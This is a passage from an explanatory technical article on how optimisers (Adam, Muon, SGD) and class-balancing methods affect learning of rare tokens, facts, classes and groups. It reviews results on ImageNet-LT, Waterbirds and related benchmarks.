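Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier explanation, that text occasionally produces extreme gradients, which Adam tolerates better. The evidence now goes against this being the main cause. Adam's advantage remains when every step uses the whole dataset, which removes the noise from sampling, and Srećković and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as this noise increases. Another proposal is that Adam moves in directions where the loss curves less sharply. They confirmed that pattern, but it describes successful training without explaining why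 Adam achieves it.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that rare tokens slow SGD in large-batch training, which is how developers usually train language models. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that this is the only reason Adam outperforms SGD.

### What Muon does to a matrix

Adam treats every parameter separately, although most parameters in a language model belong to matrices. Muon works on a whole matrix. It first writes the gradient G as a sum of patterns:

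G = s₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂ · u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u₁ and v₁ are vectors of length 1, and u₁v₁ᵀ is the matrix of all products of an entry of u₁ with an entry of v₁. The u vectors are perpendicular to each other, as are the v vectors. The singular values s₁, s₂ and so on measure how strong each pattern is. Muon sets all of them that are not zero to 1 and updates the matrix W with the result:

W ← W − η · (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

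In practice, it applies this to a running sum of gradients and uses a fast approximation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon suits the way language models store facts. In a linear associative memory, a matrix W turns a vector for a question into a vector for its answer. For example, the question might be where the United Nations headquarters is, and the answer New York City. If the question vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, W can store many facts as a sum of patterns, one per fact. Common facts produce stronger patterns in the gradient than rare facts do, but Muon gives all the patterns equal weight.

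A two-by-two matrix shows how Muon differs from sign descent. Suppose a common fact contributes 0.025 to every entry of the gradient, and a fact 5,000 times as rare contributes 0.000005 to the two diagonal entries and −0.000005 to the other two. All four entries remain positive, so sign descent changes all four weights by the same amount, which is the common fact's pattern. The rare fact has no effect on the update until the common one is nearly learned. Muon separates the two patterns and applies both with equal strength.

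### Facts about invented people

Wang and colleagues first tested which parts of a model benefit from Muon. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on web text for 10,000 steps. The loss on new text was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the matrices that earlier research had linked to stored facts gave 3.59, most of the improvement. Using it only for the matrices that determine which tokens the model attends to gave 3.89. All of these runs used Adam for the input and output layers, where each token has its own vector.

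To test how well the model learned rare facts, they trained it on questions about invented people, such as where someone was born or worked. The most common person appeared in 196,608 training questions, and each of the 16,384 rarest appeared in six. The table gives the share of answers whose first token was correct.

| Optimiser and steps | 96 questions per person | 24 questions per person | 6 questions per person |
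|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 5,000 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 32.0% |
| Muon, 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Adam, 5,000 | 93.6% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| Adam, 10,000 | 100% | 89.0% | 26.4% |
| SGD, 10,000 | 42.2% | 29.4% | 12.6% |

Much of Muon's large advantage on the rarest people after 10,000 steps may come from faster learning in general, since Adam's results after 10,000 steps look similar to Muon's after 5,000, with Muon slightly ahead on the rarer groups. Muon's advantage on rare facts was clearer in a second version of the model, which used a different kind of internal layer. Muon after 5,000 steps and Adam after 10,000 both scored 99.8% on people with 96 questions, but on the rarest people Muon scored 51.0% and Adam 24.4%.

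On real text, Wang and colleagues compared the overall loss and the structure of the matrices, but not the loss on rare tokens. The experiment with invented people is therefore the main evidence that Muon helps a language model with rare cases.

### What the proof assumes

The proof concerns a single associative memory with K facts. The question vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the answer vectors. Facts occur at only two frequencies, one for common facts and one for rare ones. Training starts from zero and takes one step. Adam is used without its running averages, which reduces it to sign descent. The proof concerns the probability the model gives to the correct answer for its worst fact once that probability is at least 1 − ε for its best fact.

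With Muon, the worst fact also has a probability of at least about 1 − ε when K is large. With gradient descent, its probability approaches zero as K grows. In an example with 999 facts, where the common ones are 16 times as frequent as the rare ones, the formula for gradient descent gives a rare fact a probability of about 0.2% when a common fact reaches 90%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Adam's result depends on the vectors. It can be perfectly balanced, but for some vectors the worst fact's probability also approaches zero. Wang and colleagues extended the proof for Muon to many steps.

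They checked the assumption about perpendicular vectors on 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and found average angles close to 90 degrees. Exact perpendicularity is a much stricter condition, because at most 4,000 facts can have mutually perpendicular vectors if each vector has 4,000 entries. The proof is best read as an explanation of how Muon could help, rather than a guarantee for real models.

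### Later support and a challenge

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) supports part of this account. It tested a similar memory with 100,000 items whose frequencies followed a power law. After one step, Muon had stored far more associations than gradient descent. Increasing the batch size continued to help Muon beyond the point where it stopped helping SGD. This comparison does not show that Muon has an advantage over Adam.

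Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show mathematically in *From Parallel to Sequential* that Muon does not always learn strong and weak patterns at the same rate. When the noise in a batch is large compared with the gradient, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, so it learns strong patterns first, much as gradient descent does. Their theory is about patterns in a matrix rather than rare tokens, but rare facts tend to produce weak patterns, so Muon's advantage on them may shrink with small batches. Repeating the test on invented people at several batch sizes would show whether it does.

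Learning weak patterns sooner does not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel that also revealed the label during training. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned mainly the digits and did better than Muon on images where the pixel no longer helped. When the pixel was bright, SGD relied on it and Muon did better.

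### What an optimiser cannot add

Two models with the same average loss can perform differently on rare cases because they were trained with different optimisers. In Wang and colleagues' one-layer memory, gradient descent left a much larger gap than Muon between the best-learned and worst-learned facts at the same loss. The difference may be temporary. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found that, in a linear model with three unequal classes, Muon did best on the worst class early in training, but all the optimisers eventually reached the same solution.

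An optimiser also cannot supply facts missing from the training data, such as a stranger's birthday. The model trained with Muon could answer questions about the rarest invented people because the training set contained the answers. If those answers had been wrong, the model would have learned the errors faster too.

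## Image recognition when most classes have few photographs

Image recognition researchers usually correct for class size rather than change the optimiser. They change which pictures the model trains on, how much each picture counts, or how the model turns its scores into an answer.

The standard test for this problem is ImageNet-LT (LT for "long-tailed"). *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) introduced it. ImageNet-LT leaves out most of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of animals and objects with similar numbers of each, so that the largest class has 1,280 pictures and the smallest has 5. The training set has 115,846 pictures, according to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), and the test set has 50 pictures of every class.

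Researchers report accuracy separately for three groups of classes. Many-shot classes have more than 100 training pictures, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20. ImageNet-LT has 391 many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained an image network called ResNeXt-50 in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 65.9% of test pictures from many-shot classes, 37.5% from medium-shot classes and 7.7% from few-shot classes, with an overall accuracy of 44.4%. A version with about three times as many layers reached only 10.4% on few-shot classes. *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023) reports a similar pattern for ordinary training, with accuracies of 66.8%, 40.8% and 12.1% for many-, medium-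 and few-shot classes.

The few-shot classes have at most 2,584 training pictures, about 2% of the total, but they count for 13.6% of the overall score because the test set is balanced. Failure on these classes is therefore less hidden in the average than it would be if the test pictures followed the natural class proportions.

### Showing rare pictures more often

Re-sampling changes how often the model sees each class. If class j has n(j) training pictures and there are C classes, each picture drawn for training comes from class j with probability

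p(j) = n(j)^q / [n(1)^q + … + n(C)^q]

Classes appear in training in their natural mix when q = 1 and equally often when q = 0, with q = 1/2 in between. Kang and colleagues also tried a progressive version, which moves gradually from the natural mix to the equal one during training.

| Sampling | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix (q = 1) | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
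| Square root (q = 1/2) | 64.3% | 41.2% | 17.0% | 46.8% |
| Equal (q = 0) | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Progressive | 61.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |

All three kinds of re-sampling improve few-shot accuracy, but they repeat the same few pictures. Under equal sampling, each class gets about 116 draws per epoch. Each picture in a class of five therefore appears about 23 times per epoch, or about 2,100 times over the 90 epochs of training, while a picture from the largest class appears only about eight times in all. The network can memorise the five pictures without learning to recognise others of the same class, which may be why equal sampling did worse than square-root sampling even on few-shot classes.

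Discarding pictures from common classes instead avoids the repetition but wastes data. Cutting every class to five pictures would leave 5,000 of the 115,846. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) point out in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* that the discarded pictures may be valuable for learning features, the visual properties that help the network tell classes apart.

### Giving rare pictures more weight

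Re-weighting keeps every picture and multiplies the loss on each one by a weight. The obvious weight is 1/n for a class with n pictures, which gives a picture from the smallest class of ImageNet-LT 256 times the weight of one from the largest. Cui and colleagues note that this weighting works poorly on large, naturally unbalanced datasets.

They argue that it overestimates how much information the common classes contain, because the thousandth picture of a golden retriever probably resembles one of the first 999. In their simplified model, a class consists of N distinct prototypes. The effective number E(n) is the expected number of prototypes that n pictures cover. The next picture duplicates a covered prototype with probability E(n)/N and otherwise adds a new one, so

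E(n + 1) = E(n) + 1 − E(n)/N

Starting from E(1) = 1, this gives

E(n) = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

Each picture's loss then gets a weight proportional to 1/E(n). With β = 0.999, which corresponds to 1,000 prototypes, a class with five pictures has an effective number of 4.99 and a class with 1,280 pictures has one of about 722. A picture in the smaller class therefore gets about 145 times the weight of a picture in the larger class, compared with 256 times if the weights were proportional to 1/n.

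Raising β from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the ratio from about 20:1 to about 240:1. Nobody can observe the number of prototypes, so developers choose β by trial and error. Cui and colleagues use the same value for every class, although photographs of restaurants surely vary more than photographs of a particular coin.

The evidence for these weights is mixed. Cui and colleagues reported significant gains on several long-tailed datasets. But on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, Kang and colleagues reached 61.7% accuracy with ordinary training. The published figure for the effective-number weights, combined with a loss that emphasises difficult pictures, was 61.1%. The two runs came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain the gap. Weights can also lose their effect in large networks that fit every training example, as explained in the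 section on Waterbirds.

### Dividing by class frequency

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, corrected the model's answers directly. An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each class is given the picture, and this estimate depends partly on how common the class is:

P(class | picture) ∝ P(class) · P(picture | class)

That is the right estimate when new pictures have the same mix of classes as the training pictures. But the goal on ImageNet-LT is to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of all the classes. The best answer is then the class with the highest P(picture | class), which can be found by dividing each predicted probability by the class's frequency in the training data.

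Suppose there are two classes, and the rare one makes up 1% of the training pictures. For some picture, the model gives the rare class a probability of 20% and the common class 80%. Dividing by the frequencies gives 0.20/0.01 = 20 and 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81. Rescaled to add up to one, the probability of the rare class becomes

20 / (20 + 0.81) ≈ 96%

The original probability of 20% was 20 times the class's 1% frequency, so the picture contained strong evidence for the rare class. After the adjustment, the model predicts the rare class whenever that class's original probability is above 1%.

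A network computes a score f(y) for each class y, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling. Dividing a probability by a frequency therefore means subtracting a logarithm from a score. The model chooses the class with the largest

f(y) − τ · log π(y)

where π(y) is the frequency of class y in the training data. With τ = 1 this is exactly the division above. Menon and colleagues recommend tuning τ, because the probabilities from neural networks are often inaccurate.

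This version needs no retraining. A second version adds log π(y) to the scores during training and leaves it out during prediction. To reach the same loss on a picture from a class with five photographs, the network must score the correct class higher than a class with 1,280 photographs by an extra log 256, or about 5.5. This pushes the network to separate rare classes more clearly from common ones.

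A ResNet-50 network trained in the ordinary way scored 46.9% overall on ImageNet-LT. Adjusting the finished model raised this to 50.3%, and adjusting the loss instead raised it to 51.1%. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) extends the loss adjustment to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

Combining corrections can overcorrect for class imbalance. Menon and colleagues warn against adjusting both the loss and the finished model, because the second adjustment distorts probabilities that are already balanced. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a similar problem on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding equal sampling to logit adjustment raised few-shot accuracy from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered many-shot accuracy from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall accuracy from 47.2% to 45.0%.

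### False alarms

These corrections can also make a classifier label too many common cases as rare, a problem that a balanced test set can hide. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of rare cases and 90% of common ones, and 100 of 10,000 cases are rare. It finds 90 rare cases but also labels 990 common ones as rare, so only about 8% of its "rare" labels are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, 90% of its "rare" labels would be correct.

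*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found this problem when models sorted cells by type. It compared six losses in nine settings and measured recall, the share of rare cells the model found, and precision, the share of its "rare" answers that were correct. Logit adjustment improved recall but had the lowest precision of the six on rare cells. Class-balanced loss, Cui and colleagues' method, raised precision by 3.1 points and recall by 5.4 points over ordinary training. So logit adjustment, though it does better on ImageNet-LT, may be a poor choice when each false alarm leads to an expensive follow-up test.

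### Learning features first and balancing later

Kang and colleagues asked which part of the network suffers from the imbalance. Most of an image network turns the picture into a list of numbers z, its features. The final layer, called the classifier, has a vector w(y) for each class and computes the score

f(y) = w(y) · z + b(y)

where b(y) is a constant for the class. They first trained the whole network on the natural mix for 90 epochs. Then they froze the features, gave the final layer new random values, and trained only this layer for ten epochs with equal sampling.

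Few-shot accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.4% and medium-shot accuracy from 37.5% to 46.2%, but many-shot accuracy fell from 65.9% to 61.8%. Overall accuracy was 49.6%, higher than with any sampling method in the table above. The ordinary network had therefore learned features that could distinguish many more pictures from rare classes than its final layer classified correctly.

In a separate comparison, retraining the whole network in the second stage gave lower accuracy than retraining only the final layer (24.5% versus 27.0% on few-shot classes, and 46.3% versus 49.5% overall). Features learned from the natural mix of classes also gave higher overall accuracy than features learned with re-sampling. Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features. This fits Laurent's mathematical result that common subcategories can help a learner find the features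 of rare ones.

Even with good features, a large gap remains between 27.4% and 61.8%. Five pictures may not show how a class varies, for example in colour, pose and background, and changing the final layer cannot add that information.

Kang and colleagues also found a way to balance the final layer without retraining it. After ordinary training, common classes had longer vectors w(y), which gave them higher scores. Dividing each vector by a power of its length raised few-shot accuracy to 30.7%, and overall accuracy was 49.4%.

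This correction depends on the optimiser. Menon and colleagues found that common classes had longer vectors after training with SGD, but that after training with Adam the lengths were unrelated to class size or even greater for rare classes. They present logit adjustment as consistently better than changing the lengths. On ImageNet-LT, however, the best length correction scored 50.6%, slightly above the 50.3% from applying logit adjustment to a finished model, so only the version of logit adjustment that changes the loss was clearly ahead.

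### Making up new rare examples

Another remedy is to create artificial examples of the rare class. Chawla and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), in 2002. It takes a rare example a, picks one of its nearest neighbours b from the same class, and creates a new example somewhere on the line between them:

new example = a + λ · (b − a)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If two patients with a rare disease are 40 and 50 years old and λ is 0.6, the invented patient is 46, and all the other measurements also lie 60% of the way from the first patient to the second.

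SMOTE avoids repeating examples exactly, but it assumes that everything between two rare examples is also a plausible rare example. This is doubtful for photographs, since blending two pictures of birds pixel by pixel gives a double exposure. In tables of measurements, the line between two rare examples may pass through a region where most cases belong to the common class. Cui and colleagues mention noise in the new examples as a remaining source of error.

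Later evidence gives little reason to use SMOTE routinely. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) tested SMOTE and other balancing methods on tabular data with two classes. Balancing helped weak classifiers but did not improve the predictions of strong modern ones. SMOTE may still be useful with a simple classifier, but developers should compare it with a model trained without balancing, using a tuned decision threshold.

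### When a probability matters more than a class

Doctors often need to know how likely a disease is, and balancing the classes distorts the estimated probability. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues raised this objection in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They trained logistic regression models, a simple and widely used way to predict risk, on simulated data and on data for diagnosing ovarian cancer. They compared making no correction with repeating rare cases, discarding common ones and using SMOTE.

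All three corrections made the models greatly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. The corrected models were also no better at ranking patients by risk. They detected more of the rare cases at the usual 50% threshold, but lowering the threshold of the uncorrected model had a similar effect.

In the example of the 1% class, if the original 20% is accurate, 20 of every 100 patients with that score have the disease. A doctor who reads the balanced figure of 96% would wrongly expect almost all of them to have it.

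If the aim is a decision rather than a probability, the threshold should depend on the harm from each kind of error. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above

harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

If a missed case is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1%, so a patient at 20% should be treated. Comparing the balanced figure of 96% with 50% leads to the same decision. If a missed case is only three times as harmful, the threshold is 25% and the same patient should not be treated, even though the balanced figure is still above 50%. Choosing to minimise the balanced error in this example therefore means counting a missed rare case as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

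The objection therefore does not apply to balancing when the goal is equal accuracy on every class, as on ImageNet-LT. Adjusting a model after training also keeps its original probabilities available. If the model was instead trained with the adjusted loss, adding τ · log π(y) back to its scores recovers probability estimates for the natural class mix.

Probabilities from ordinary training can also be inaccurate. In *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations*, the ordinary model's confidence on ImageNet-LT differed from its accuracy by about 16 points on average. Some of that gap may come from testing on a balanced set after training on an unbalanced one. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied a much simpler model, so their results do not show how large the distortion would be in an image network.

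### Starting from a pretrained model

The scores above come from networks trained only on ImageNet-LT. Most of the best recent results come from methods that start with a model already trained on a much larger collection of pictures. One common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest match.

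*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of fine-tuning CLIP, that is, continuing its training on new data. Full fine-tuning can change all of the image network's parameters. The paper's own method, LIFT, trains a new final layer and some parameters inside the network, 0.62 million in all, which is less than 1% of the model. All the fine-tuned models in the table used the logit-adjusted loss.

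| Method | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 68.3% |
| Final layer only | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| LIFT | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

The best model trained from scratch in the comparison scored 60.9% overall and 41.0% on few-shot classes. CLIP scored higher before it was trained on any pictures from the training set.

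Pretrained models still need the older corrections. An early version of LIFT with ordinary cross-entropy reached 33.7% accuracy on few-shot classes, half of what CLIP scores without further training. Logit adjustment raised this to 61.7% but lowered accuracy on many-shot classes by five points. Starting the final layer from CLIP's representation of each class name, instead of random numbers, raised few-shot accuracy to 71.5%. The name helps most when there are few pictures, because it adds what CLIP learned about the class from captions.

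### Does full fine-tuning harm rare classes?

In this comparison, full fine-tuning gave the best many-shot accuracy, but few-shot accuracy fell to 53.8%, almost 14 points below CLIP without further training. In *LIFT+*, Shi, Wei and Li (2025) repeated the experiments with corrected code and again found that full fine-tuning did worse overall than training only the final layer, with 71.6% against 73.6% on ImageNet-LT and 46.6% against 48.4% on Places-LT, a similar dataset of scenes.

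The paper attributes the drop to a difference in features between training and new pictures. After full fine-tuning, the features of a rare class's training pictures are distributed differently around the class average than those of new pictures of the same class. Logit adjustment corrects for how common a class is, but it assumes that these distributions are the same. When they differ, the model underestimates how well a new picture fits a rare class. Changing only a small share of the parameters mostly avoids this. Even a random set of parameters gave 72.2% on few-shot classes, so how many parameters change seems to matter more than which ones.

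But a second stage of training can apparently prevent most of the harm from full fine-tuning. An earlier method, BALLAD, fully fine-tunes CLIP, then freezes it and trains a small added layer on re-sampled data. Shi and colleagues list its accuracy as 69.8% on few-shot classes and 75.7% overall. This suggests that full fine-tuning is mainly a problem when nothing rebalances the model afterwards, although other differences in BALLAD's training may explain part of the result.

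In *LT-Soups*, Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of common to rare classes in CIFAR-100 and found that light fine-tuning did very well when most classes were rare, but less well when the classes were more balanced or most of them were common. They propose fine-tuning several models on balanced subsets, averaging their parameters, and then retraining the final layer on all the data to recover accuracy on common classes. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) adds a training term to LIFT and similar methods, and reports that this raises accuracy on medium-shot and few-shot classes without lowering it on many-shot ones.

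### Rare in the benchmark but common on the web

The high scores on ImageNet-LT probably overstate how well pretrained models recognize rare things. The dataset's large classes were chosen at random, so its few-shot classes include ordinary objects with thousands of pictures online. Without further training, CLIP is nearly as accurate on the few-shot classes (67.7%) as on the many-shot classes (69.2%), which suggests that the few-shot classes were not especially rare in its own training data.

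iNaturalist 2018 is a harder test because the numbers of pictures reflect how often people photographed each species. Shi and colleagues found that CLIP without further training could often identify broad groups such as kingdoms, but did poorly on species. *SciLT* (2026) found large gains from pretrained models on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, mostly on few-shot classes, but only marginal gains on iNaturalist.

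LIFT shows the same contrast. On ImageNet-LT, its few-shot accuracy was 32 points higher than that of the best model trained from scratch. On iNaturalist, it was only 7 points higher, and many-shot accuracy was 5 points lower.

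## Waterbirds: a rare combination inside common classes

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird pictures in which both classes are common and only one combination of bird and background is very rare. Counting the labels therefore doesn't reveal the rare cases, as it does in ImageNet-LT, where they are small classes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake background and 95% of the landbirds appear on a forest background.

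| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 images, or 1.2%. A model could classify 95% of the training set correctly using only the background. This would be shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no causal link to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes cases from real data. One model recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another detected pneumonia from X-ray markers that differed between hospitals.

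Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy separately on the four combinations of bird and background to detect the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies, here usually the one for waterbirds on land. They trained a ResNet-50 network, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so errors on 40% of the waterbirds on land lower it by less than half a percentage point.

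### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

L(θ) = max over groups g of L(g, θ)

where L(g, θ) is the average loss on group g. Always training on the group that currently looks worst can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues used a smoother procedure. It gives each group a weight q(g), with all the weights equal at the start, and then repeats four steps:

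1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ), where η sets how fast the weights change.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take a step of gradient descent on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose the loss is 2 on waterbirds on land, 0.4 on landbirds on water, and 0.05 and 0.1 on the two large groups. With η = 0.5, drawing one example from each group raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 25% to about 45%. If the model improves on waterbirds on land, their weight grows more slowly, and another group's weight can overtake it.

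Re-weighting and re-sampling instead use fixed proportions based on group sizes. With tuned settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal sampling from all groups and 91.4% for group DRO. The gap between equal sampling and group DRO was larger on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a shortcut for detecting contradictions. There, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

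### Why group DRO needs regularisation

These results depend on regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. The first adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, and on Waterbirds they made this penalty 10,000 times stronger than usual. The second, early stopping, ended training after one epoch instead of 300. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to train models to recognise blond hair. The rare group there is blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images.

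| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under standard settings, both group DRO and ordinary training fit practically every training image. The loss is then near zero even on the worst group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. The paper concludes that group DRO does no better than ordinary training in this situation. That is true on CelebA, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 points even without extra regularisation.

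Regularisation alone makes the problem worse. It stops the model from fitting every training image, and minimising the average loss puts the resulting errors on the rare group. With the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 35.7% of its worst group right, even on the training images. Group DRO with the same penalty got 97.5% right. The penalty also narrowed the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones, so most of group DRO's accuracy carried over.

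The remaining gap was much larger for the smallest group (15.4 points) than for the largest (1.0 point). Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant that has to be tuned. This inflates the loss most for small groups, so training focuses more on them. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

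### Memorising 56 pictures

A large network can classify all 56 waterbirds on land correctly without learning what a waterbird looks like. It can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions. Memorising is useful for isolated facts, which the next section covers, but here it does not help the network classify a new image of a duck in a forest.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to rely on the background because this requires less memorising. It leaves 240 exceptions to memorise in Waterbirds, whereas relying on the bird's appearance may leave more if many of the birds are hard to recognise.

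One experiment tested the effect of model size by training classifiers on image features from a fixed, pretrained network, with each group given the same total weight in the loss. The best small model, which used 90 random combinations of the features, had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. In simulated data, larger models no longer had higher worst-group error when all groups were the same size or when noise replaced the shortcut.

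If this explanation is right, removing data should help. When every group is cut to 56 images, the background no longer predicts the type of bird, so there is no shortcut to learn. That leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. In the 2020 experiments, a large model trained on a subset of this size did about as well as a small model trained on the full set, both on average and on the worst group. Giving rare images more weight had much less effect on large models.

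### Why the weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that re-weighting can stop having an effect. Re-weighting, also called importance weighting, normally reduces errors on rare examples but increases errors on common ones. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, this trade-off disappears because there are no training errors left to reduce.

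A two-dimensional example shows what happens instead. Put one rare example at (1, 0) and one common example at (−1, 0), and give the rare one k times the weight. A linear classifier computes the score

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b

and answers "rare" when the score is positive. If training starts from zero, a₂ stays at zero because neither point has a second coordinate. The boundary is then the vertical line at x₁ = −b/a₁. Once the classifier gets both points right by a wide margin, the cross-entropy loss is approximately

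k · exp(−(a₁ + b)) + exp(−(a₁ − b))

Training brings the two terms into balance at b = (log k)/2, which is about 2.3 for k = 100, so the weight moves the boundary towards the common example. But a₁ keeps growing, because larger scores always reduce the loss a little further. The boundary is at −0.23 when a₁ is 10 and at −0.12 when a₁ is 20, and it continues towards 0, where it would be without weights. The model therefore classifies a new example at (−0.2, 0) as rare at first and as common later.

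Adding points farther from the boundary would not change its final position, because their losses shrink much faster than those of the nearest points. In general, the boundary of a linear classifier trained this way approaches the one that is as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights in the loss, so reweighting or repeating examples has no lasting effect. Removing examples can move the boundary if it changes which ones are nearest.

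A penalty on large parameters stops a₁ from growing, so the boundary stays where the weights moved it. Early stopping has a similar effect. The effect of a weight of 100 therefore depends on the strength of the penalty or the length of training.

Mathematical proofs of this behaviour covered only linear networks, so Byrd and Lipton tested ordinary ones. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of new pictures that the network labelled as dogs. A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025)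 repeated the main experiments with consistent results.

The effect of weights can fade slowly. In the two-point example, a₁ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, although developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore still be useful in short training runs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses theoretically how weights change how fast linear models converge on such data.

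### Retraining the last layer

A network that uses the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water scored 38.4% on the normal images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

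When the task was to recognise the background instead of the bird, networks relied partly on the bird, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4%. So the problem is not simply that backgrounds are easier to learn than birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the final layer gives the background too much influence, and that it is enough to retrain this layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, resembles the two-stage training of Kang and colleagues but balances the four groups instead of the classes. Balancing only the classes would leave 95% of the waterbirds on water. It works as follows:

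1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take a separate set of labelled images, keep all those from the smallest group and cut the other groups to the same size. For Waterbirds this leaves about 500 images.
3. Freeze the network and train a new final layer on these images, with a penalty that sets many of its parameters to zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random selections from the larger groups, and average the resulting layers.

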